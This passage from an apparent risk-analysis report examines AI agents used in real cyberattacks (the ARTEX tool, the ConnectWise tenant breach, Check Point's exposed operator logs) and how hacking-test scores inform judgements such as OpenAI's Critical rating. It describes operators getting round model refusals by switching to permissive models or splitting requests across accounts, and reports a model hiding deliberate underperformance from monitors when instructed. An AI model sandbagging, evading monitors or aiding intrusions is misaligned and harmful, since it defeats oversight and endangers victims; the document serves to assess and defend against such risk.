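The FBI also reports that attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike investigated the campaign and found that the attacker got into a loan-enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly with a DeepSeek model but also used Claude Code and Grok, so those tools may also have contributed to the theft. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence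 that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, CrowdStrike has also made the much larger claim that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The article does not explain what counted as a breach, and the ConnectWise case shows how much that definition can matter.

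### How many tenants did the attackers enter?

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it had standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from the service to sign in to those tenants. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021.

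In one version of its alert, the FBI states that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, but in the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" them. The second wording matches Microsoft's clarification that its figure counted attempts, not confirmed breaches, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

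Some of the attempts succeeded. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' tenants, found successful sign-ins in more than 300 tenants.

| Count | What it measures | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Attempted sign-ins with stolen application credentials | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 tenants | Sign-in activity from an address the attackers used | Huntress |
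| More than 300 tenants | Successful sign-ins among those | Huntress |
| 0 of 327 accounts | Successful password guesses, in a separate effort with over 151,000 failures | Microsoft |

If all 300 tenants are among the 2,250 that Microsoft counted, the attackers entered at least 13 per cent of the tenants they tried. The share may be higher, because Huntress sees only part of the attack. Microsoft warned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers accessed customer data. ConnectWise cannot tell whether they did, because it cannot see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

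Another widely repeated figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, is also unclear. The Vanguard USA quotes Microsoft applying it to the 2,250 tenants, but it also appears as the peak rate of the password guessing, which never succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the attackers used the stolen credentials to make a little over 200 sign-ins in just under four minutes, or roughly 50 a minute.

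It is also hard to tell what the agents contributed. Microsoft says they accelerated the scanning, the password guessing and the misuse of application permissions. But nobody has publicly explained how the attackers stole the credentials, the step that made everything else possible. Huntress saw the sign-ins go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this indicated a script working from a list. Either an agent or a person could have written that script. The case is therefore better evidence of how much access one stolen credential can give than of how well an agent can break in.

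### What the operators' own records contain

Check Point, another security company, could see more clearly who did what because ten ARTEX installations were so badly configured that researchers could read their databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' actions. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) report three of the campaigns.

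| What the operator wanted | Duration | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps, from 10 services | About two weeks | More than 300, with passwords | 3 |
| Login data for mobile-game accounts, from 13 sites | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets | About 3.3 per cent of a sample, so perhaps 6,000 |
| Cryptocurrency, with 292 objectives | 4 days | 230 security findings | No money |

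In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked how the work was going and which target was closest to being breached. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator also occasionally changed the agents' priorities. The agents found weaknesses, got into databases and checked whether the certificates worked, so people did very little of the work. What the agents obtained looked about 100 times more valuable than it was.

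The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, which is 360 times AISI's limit for one attempt at The Last Ones. The operator spread them over ten services and many agents rather than using them in a single long run. The model cost was only $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate, which suggests that attackers can afford far more computation than most tests allow.

The agents that targeted cryptocurrency exchanged 400,791 messages and stole nothing. They sometimes mistook a server's success reply for proof that they had moved the money. IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals, but Spider's Web reports that he let the agents look for more victims when the first attempts failed. Either way, nobody seems to have corrected the agents' mistake in time, which is a drawback of leaving them unsupervised.

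Refusals did more to change which models attackers used than to stop them from attacking. In Check Point's records, safeguards activated only on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then moved to more permissive Chinese models. In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI's models refused requests and the company disabled a linked account, but the man already had DeepSeek.

### Other reported cases

Several other reports describe targets without giving the number of successful attacks. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports Microsoft's finding that Storm-3358, a criminal group apparently based in Cambodia, used ARTEX against financial firms, mostly in Southeast Asia. Republic World reports that Japanese investigators found ARTEX on six overseas servers aimed at about 80 businesses. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected Chinese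 group whose agent mapped Asian technology firms and chose its own tools.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched public code for login secrets and then acted inside the organisations those secrets belonged to. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found attackers using stolen keys for AI services to pay for the search for more keys. The victims were paying for the attackers' computing, so even a low success rate could keep the operation going.

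### RAND's study of novices

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks. The cases give this claim only limited support. Storm-0940 has been active for five years, and the man in Zhuhai could break into organisations without his agent. The operators Check Point reported on were careless with their own consoles, but they may still have been skilled.

In its first study, RAND tested whether AI chatbots helped people solve capture-the-flag challenges. Novices and more technical users, some with a cybersecurity background, had eight hours to attempt a set of them. Chatbots from August 2025 made no statistically significant improvement to their performance, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

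The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge, and mostly stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

RAND compared people working with chatbots against agents that its researchers ran themselves. No novice used an agent, although the title refers to novices. The agents also used newer models, so the results cannot separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of letting it act on its own. To measure uplift, RAND would have to randomly assign novices to work with an agent, a chatbot or neither.

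RAND's conclusion is still reasonable for these challenges. If an agent needs no expertise from the person who starts it, a novice who can install it should do about as well as a researcher. It is less clear whether this holds in a longer attack, where the person may have to notice that the agent is wrong. In the cryptocurrency campaign, for example, a novice might have missed the agent's mistake and wrongly believed he was rich.

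### Which cases were of medium complexity?

The grades below use the working definition, which excludes attacks that stay on one machine and account and attacks that face a capable security team. The grades are provisional because investigators have not published estimates of how long these attacks would take humans.

| Case | Likely grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Medium or above | Large companies and governments may have had security teams responding |
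| ConnectWise | Medium after the first theft | Nobody has explained how the attackers got the credentials |
| South Korean banks | Uncertain | Public details do not establish how far the attacker moved beyond the two systems |
| iPhone certificates | Probably medium in some services | Some break-ins may have involved only one machine |
| Game accounts | Partly below medium | One large set of login data was in a file open to the internet |
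| Zhuhai | No completed intrusion by the agent | The man completed three himself |

*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case from the security company Barracuda that fits this topic better than most. An agent started with an unused cloud key, used each system or token to reach the next, and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The paper's description is brief and second-hand.

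Ordinary protection stopped some attacks of this kind. The FBI records that security software on a company's machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control its accounts. The Astra models did get past defensive software in Zero Energy. The results probably differ because most ARTEX operators used cheaper, weaker models and because AISI had turned off some protections. Tests of the best unrestricted models may therefore overestimate what an ordinary attacker can do now.

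### Emails and publication

In these cases, investigators describe agents stealing data and taking over accounts. They do not describe an agent writing to a victim's customers in an employee's name or publishing stolen records. The attacker copied the information of 67,000 people in South Korea, but the published reports do not establish whether anyone released it.

The ConnectWise attackers could have done something similar to what happened in the heating firm's case. Todyl, a security company quoted by ITPro, said the stolen access made it technically possible for them to read and write mail in customers' accounts. Microsoft reported changes to permissions and credentials in some tenants, but no false emails. The attackers may not have wanted to send any, because Storm-0940 mainly steals data and a strange message to a supplier could have exposed it.

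AI already supports a great deal of deception, but people appear to run most of it. A group that Microsoft (2026) links to Russian foreign intelligence used AI to support much of a phishing campaign that led to data theft from Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft does not say that an agent ran the campaign. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon also found an ARTEX campaign that used live deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

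In 2025, the FBI received more than 22,000 fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the true figures may be higher, since victims may not know that AI wrote a message. The figures do not separate scams run entirely by an agent from those in which a person used a chatbot to improve one email.

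### Have agents changed more than speed and volume?

Many security specialists see little new in the techniques. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that six named groups use the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows". Todd argues in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that intruders often relied on trust that organisations had already granted. According to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, many attacks exploited weak or known passwords and the lack of a second login check. Anthropic similarly says the 2025 campaign used about as many techniques as attackers the company rates as medium risk. The campaign stood out because an agent organised the techniques.

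This view fits the evidence, but making more attempts does not always help an attacker. Storm-0940 made 151,000 failed password guesses, and almost 98 per cent of that activity ran into account lockouts. It instead gained access to hundreds of tenants with a small number of valid credentials.

Lower cost matters more, because it changes who is worth attacking. An attack that costs c and succeeds with probability p pays off on average only if the stolen data is worth V, where:

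p × V > c

Suppose attacks on firms like the heating company succeed 5 per cent of the time. Ten days of a specialist's work at $250 an hour cost $20,000, so the data would have to be worth more than $400,000 for the attacker to make a profit on average. Check Point's certificate campaign cost at most $150 per service, which would lower that threshold to $3,000, or to $30,000 if the agent succeeded a tenth as often as the specialist. These figures leave out the attacker's time and equipment, but they show how lower costs could make existing techniques a greater danger to small firms.

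Speed matters too. If an agent enters the supplier portal at seven on a Friday evening and has administrator rights by ten, the heating firm may not find out until Monday, even though, as the FBI points out, fast agents produce a lot of detectable activity.

The agents also made choices that used to require a skilled person. The agent in Zhuhai abandoned a poor target for a more promising one, and Check Point found a case in which agents identified and carried out a supply-chain compromise on their own. Neither case required an unknown technique, but even known techniques would be a new capability for an unskilled person with a grudge.

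### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Much of this evidence exists because an attacker or an agent made a mistake. Check Point found 1,608 installations reachable from the internet but could read only ten. The Zhuhai agent exposed its own files, and the attacker in South Korea left directories open. More careful attackers may be more successful and would be less likely to appear in a report.

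Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model that way when it runs on an attacker's own machine. The security company Flashpoint found that much criminal AI tooling has disappeared from public view, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Known cases may therefore overrepresent commercial models and tools that are easy to detect.

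Other biases make agents look more dangerous than they are. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise striking attacks, and failed attempts on small firms rarely make the news. The number of ARTEX installations is also a poor measure of crime. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, counted 1,465 machines with an open console. According to Infosecurity Magazine, about 650 of these were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Only 155 also ran another tool or system that Censys classes as a threat, and some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers.

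Public alarm can lead people to count attacks that never happened. The FBI's alert coincided with outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking any of them to the tool.

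## How do test results become a judgement of misuse risk?

Known attacks are too biased a sample to show how dangerous a new model is, so assessors start from test scores. The risk also depends on how many people can use the model for an attack, how often they try and how much harm a success does. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

expected harm = attackers with access × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

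A hacking test measures only the chance of success, under conditions that differ from those of a real attack.

### How volume can outweigh skill

Suppose two criminals attack firms like the heating company, one using a weak agent and the other a strong one. The figures are invented except for the strong agent's cost per attempt, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
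|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Expected intrusions | 10 | 6 |
| Intrusions that end with records published | 40 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Expected publications | 4 | 6 |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $168 |
| Cost per intrusion | $1,000 | $560 |

The strong agent is 30 times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but the weak agent breaks into more firms. A short test would probably miss this danger, because a weak agent given ten runs would fail all of them about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and testers would then report a completion rate of zero.

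Counting publications reverses the order, because the strong agent always finishes the job. Cost also favours the strong agent. With the $10,000 that the first criminal spends, the second could make 59 attempts and expect about 18 intrusions. The number of attempts therefore outweighs skill mainly when something other than money limits the strong agent, such as a developer closing the criminal's account after 20 attempts. A developer cannot impose that limit on a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

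Very different outcomes can also have the same expected number of break-ins. If each of the 1,000 firms has its own separate 1 per cent chance of a break-in, the weak agent will usually get into between 4 and 17 of them. But if all the firms use the same portal software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's one attack works on it, then 99 campaigns in 100 achieve nothing and the other one breaks into all 1,000 firms, so the average is still ten. The Zhuhai agent's 460 failures were closer to this second case, since the agent relied on only two attacks.

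### Who can use the model

A developer can reduce the number of attackers who have access to a model without changing the model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking requests designed to get past its safety training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

With a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, someone who keeps asking may still get an answer. If someone made ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of being answered, they would get at least one answer about three times in five. The real chance should be lower, because the public service has further safeguards and OpenAI can ban the user. One answer is also far from a complete intrusion. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that people may spread an attack over several accounts in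 steps that each look acceptable, or take over a trusted user's account.

None of these controls is reliable once anyone can download a model, so an open-weight model and a closed model with the same score can pose very different risks. A closed model's score is also an early warning about the open-weight models that may match it some months later.

An attacker with an unrestricted model still has to turn the model's ability into a working operation. In the passage Mathur quotes, AISI says an attacker would first need to get into the network, then avoid or outpace any security team watching it.

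### Why a score may be too high

Most cyber ranges have no defenders, which is the most obvious reason to reduce a score, but there is little direct evidence on how large the reduction should be. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when an automated defender closed routes and changed rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own defensive technology, and such a wide spread suggests that the result depends heavily on how the network is set up.

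Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has better evidence, from 22 narrow challenges. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the average success rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws and from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. There were only a few challenges of each kind, but the result suggests that a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at evading detection. If so, a rising score on an undefended range overstates progress against defended ones.

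Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects attacks like the one on Zero Energy to be detectable, but that detection helps only if somebody acts on it. The heating firm has nobody to read an alert on a Friday night, so an assessor should make little or no reduction in its estimated risk to account for defenders.

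Testers also switch off safeguards. How an assessor should correct for this depends on what attackers would do when a model refused. If they gave up, the risk would fall almost to nothing, but the ARTEX operator switched models when blocked by safeguards. If attackers switch models, the assessor should use the score of the best model they can get to carry out the attack.

Simplified networks can make a score too high or too low. The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh said Zero Energy could be more secure than many live company networks. Diario TI, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the centre found no complete route to the goal when it reviewed the design.

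The starting position usually makes more difference. An agent that finishes 60 per cent of runs when it starts inside a network, but gets into only 5 per cent of such networks from outside, would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.05). Multiplying the two figures is valid only if they describe the same kind of network, because a firm that is easy to enter is probably also easy to move around in.

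A model's training data may also have included the answers to a test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on that version, so memorisation does not explain the whole improvement.

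### Why a score may be too low

A test can stop before the agent has had enough time to succeed. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. Astra could also use up to 64 subordinate agents, which many tests do not allow.

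OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more ability. Testers could measure how much the scaffold matters by running the same model on the same network with several different scaffolds. Attackers can keep improving a scaffold for months after the developer has published its results.

Most tests also leave out human help. In the browser test, OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or tell it where to look. OpenAI says that people who use agents to look for flaws normally give this kind of help and also steer the agent away from dead ends. The test was a good measure of autonomy, but as a measure of misuse risk it may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. An uplift study with skilled hackers would measure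 the difference.

Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on a test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could hide such underperformance from monitors when instructed to. This does not show that Astra held back in its hacking tests, and its high scores there make that less likely, but testers cannot assume that a low score from a future model reflects its full ability.

These errors do not cancel out, because they apply to different attacks. The tests' missing defenders and disabled safeguards matter most when someone uses a closed model against a large company with a security team. If the man with the grudge attacks the heating firm with an open-weight model, the corrections for both are small. He can still give the agent more time and help it when it gets stuck. The main reason to lower the score is that his agent has to start outside the network.

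### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts its models by capability and bases its precautions on the level, instead of publishing an estimate of expected harm. Developers don't usually publish such estimates, which would require guessing how many attackers there are. The framework covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking ability in February 2026. It used to assess this level with capture-the-flag tasks and the CVE-Bench tests, but it has retired both because recent models solve nearly everything in them. AISI faces the same problem and has warned that models might solve its new ranges before it finishes building them, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

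A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first requires "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. Zero-day exploits are attacks through flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. The second requires "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the model is given only a broad goal.

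OpenAI also gives a plainer version, in which the model needs "the right tools and access" and works "without a person guiding each step". This is a little easier to satisfy than the formal wording, which rules out human intervention, because a model that needed a person's help once a day would fit the plainer version.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. The browser test is among the strongest evidence for the first condition. In a similar test on an operating system, the model found several previously unknown flaws within 12 hours and used one to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. It also broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses in its own systems, while Sol broke through one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown.

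Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, its test on real systems, are harder to reconcile with the rating.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold explicitly concerns hardened systems, so Astra does not seem to meet it based on Irregular's finding.

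The disagreement may be partly about what "hardened" means. Irregular switched off one of the browser's main protections in its test, and says a full attack would have needed another flaw to get past it. OpenAI says Astra got past that kind of protection in a browser's official release. OpenAI also gave Astra a very large budget, which may explain why it succeeded where Irregular saw failures. Outsiders can't check how similar the targets were, because OpenAI withholds the products' names until their makers have fixed the flaws.

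Seven Elite challenges are also too few to rule out some ability at that level. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time ((2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06). Both models did better on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be hard than on the medium ones, which suggests that its difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what models find difficult.

The first condition is a matter of judgement, because it gives no number for "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are not obviously enough. The evidence for the second condition became stronger three months after OpenAI's decision, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. Rating the model Critical on incomplete evidence was reasonable, because a rating that was too low could have done more harm than one that was too high. An unnecessary Critical rating slows down legitimate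 security work, as OpenAI expected its safeguards to do at launch, but too low a rating could have led OpenAI to release the model with too little protection.

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it must have stronger safeguards both during development and when customers use the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it added these safeguards. Staff then wrote an internal report on them, a safety advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the protection was sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, partly because the full version could help attackers. The public can therefore examine the capability rating in some detail but cannot check much of the basis for the final decision.

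### Emails, publication and ordinary targets

Neither Critical condition includes sending emails or publishing information. Unauthorised access is part of both, since exploiting a flaw or attacking a target normally involves it, but it counts only if the target is well protected. The intrusion at the heating firm would meet neither condition because it relied on a neglected portal, stored credentials and an employee's mailbox.

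OpenAI's threat model, which lists the attacks its safeguards must prevent, is broader. It covers cases where a model gains substantial unauthorised access, or acts against a real outside target, without being asked to by an authorised user. For misuse, OpenAI analyses three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. False emails could play a part in the third. Publishing one firm's customer records is much smaller in scale than any of the three.

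OpenAI tests some related behaviour, such as whether Astra helps with fraud or makes unauthorised transactions during office work, but it reports these results separately from the hacking rating. A model could therefore become much better at deceiving a firm's customers without moving closer to a Critical rating.

A threshold for hacking ability could be based on how much a model helps unskilled people, rather than on hardened targets. OpenAI's High threshold in its biological category works this way. It applies to models that give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, while Critical applies to models that help experts create new ones. Help for an unskilled person is also the main concern in the case of the man with a grudge.

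A model below a threshold like Critical can still do a lot of damage through medium-complexity attacks. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts on firms with neglected systems. If they make 50,000 attempts a year, they will break into 1,000 firms. The harm could grow even if the model never found an unknown flaw or defeated a hardened network.

Evidence from Britain suggests that ordinary routes of entry matter most. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which covers the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, reports that 88 per cent of incidents among large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service. These attacks were not necessarily simple, because an intruder can use an unknown flaw against a public-facing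 application. But the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, also expects AI to cause harm mainly through old weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* previewed a speech in which he said that attackers could now find and exploit these weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

According to the same review, the centre received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. An attack on the heating firm would probably be among the 1,494 reports that didn't lead to support, however badly it hurt the firm and its customers.

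There are good arguments for concentrating on hardened targets anyway. One successful attack on a power network could do more damage than thousands of small thefts. The safeguards required at the Critical level should also block many simpler attacks, since a model can refuse to help with an intrusion without checking how well protected the victim is. OpenAI says it considers both small and well-resourced operations, and assesses whole campaigns as well as single requests. A model below Critical may still be rated High, as several OpenAI models have been since February.

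These arguments work best for a closed model that has already reached the threshold. They are much weaker for a cheaper model that never reaches it, especially if people can download it and remove its safeguards. For those models, the cost of each successful intrusion into a firm with ordinary defences would be a more useful measure. Testers would need many more runs than usual to measure it. An agent that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At $10 a run, that would cost about $3,000, so paying for the runs would be easier than building enough different networks that resemble real small firms.

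### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading of Zero Energy

The National Cyber Security Centre had to decide what organisations should do about models that others build and release. Haigh called the Zero Energy result a significant step up, and thought the newest models might well be able to break into some British companies' networks.

He said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. His more worrying conclusion depends on the security of real British networks, which AISI did not measure but the centre knows from its own work. If many of them are weaker than Zero Energy, a model that can solve the range should be able to get into some of them, though he did not estimate how many.

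Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security lists his other recommendations, which affect different parts of the risk calculation:

- Removing systems from the internet if they do not need to be there leaves attackers with fewer targets.
- Fixing flaws within hours instead of days, and using passkeys or a second login check, lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.
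- Monitoring continuously, keeping tested backups and rehearsing how to isolate a compromised system reduce the harm from a success.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, only more urgent. It is sensible even if he overestimates what the models can do, because the same measures work against human attackers. That is partly why the centre can act on weaker evidence than a developer would need before withholding a model. But backups do not stop an intruder from publishing stolen records, and a firm with 200 employees may have nobody who can fix a flaw within hours.

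For the heating firm, Haigh's most practical recommendation is that organisations replace old internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor, or take them offline, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside. The supplier portal is one of these systems. Without it, suppliers would have to send their invoices some other way, but the man's agent would lose the entry point it used.
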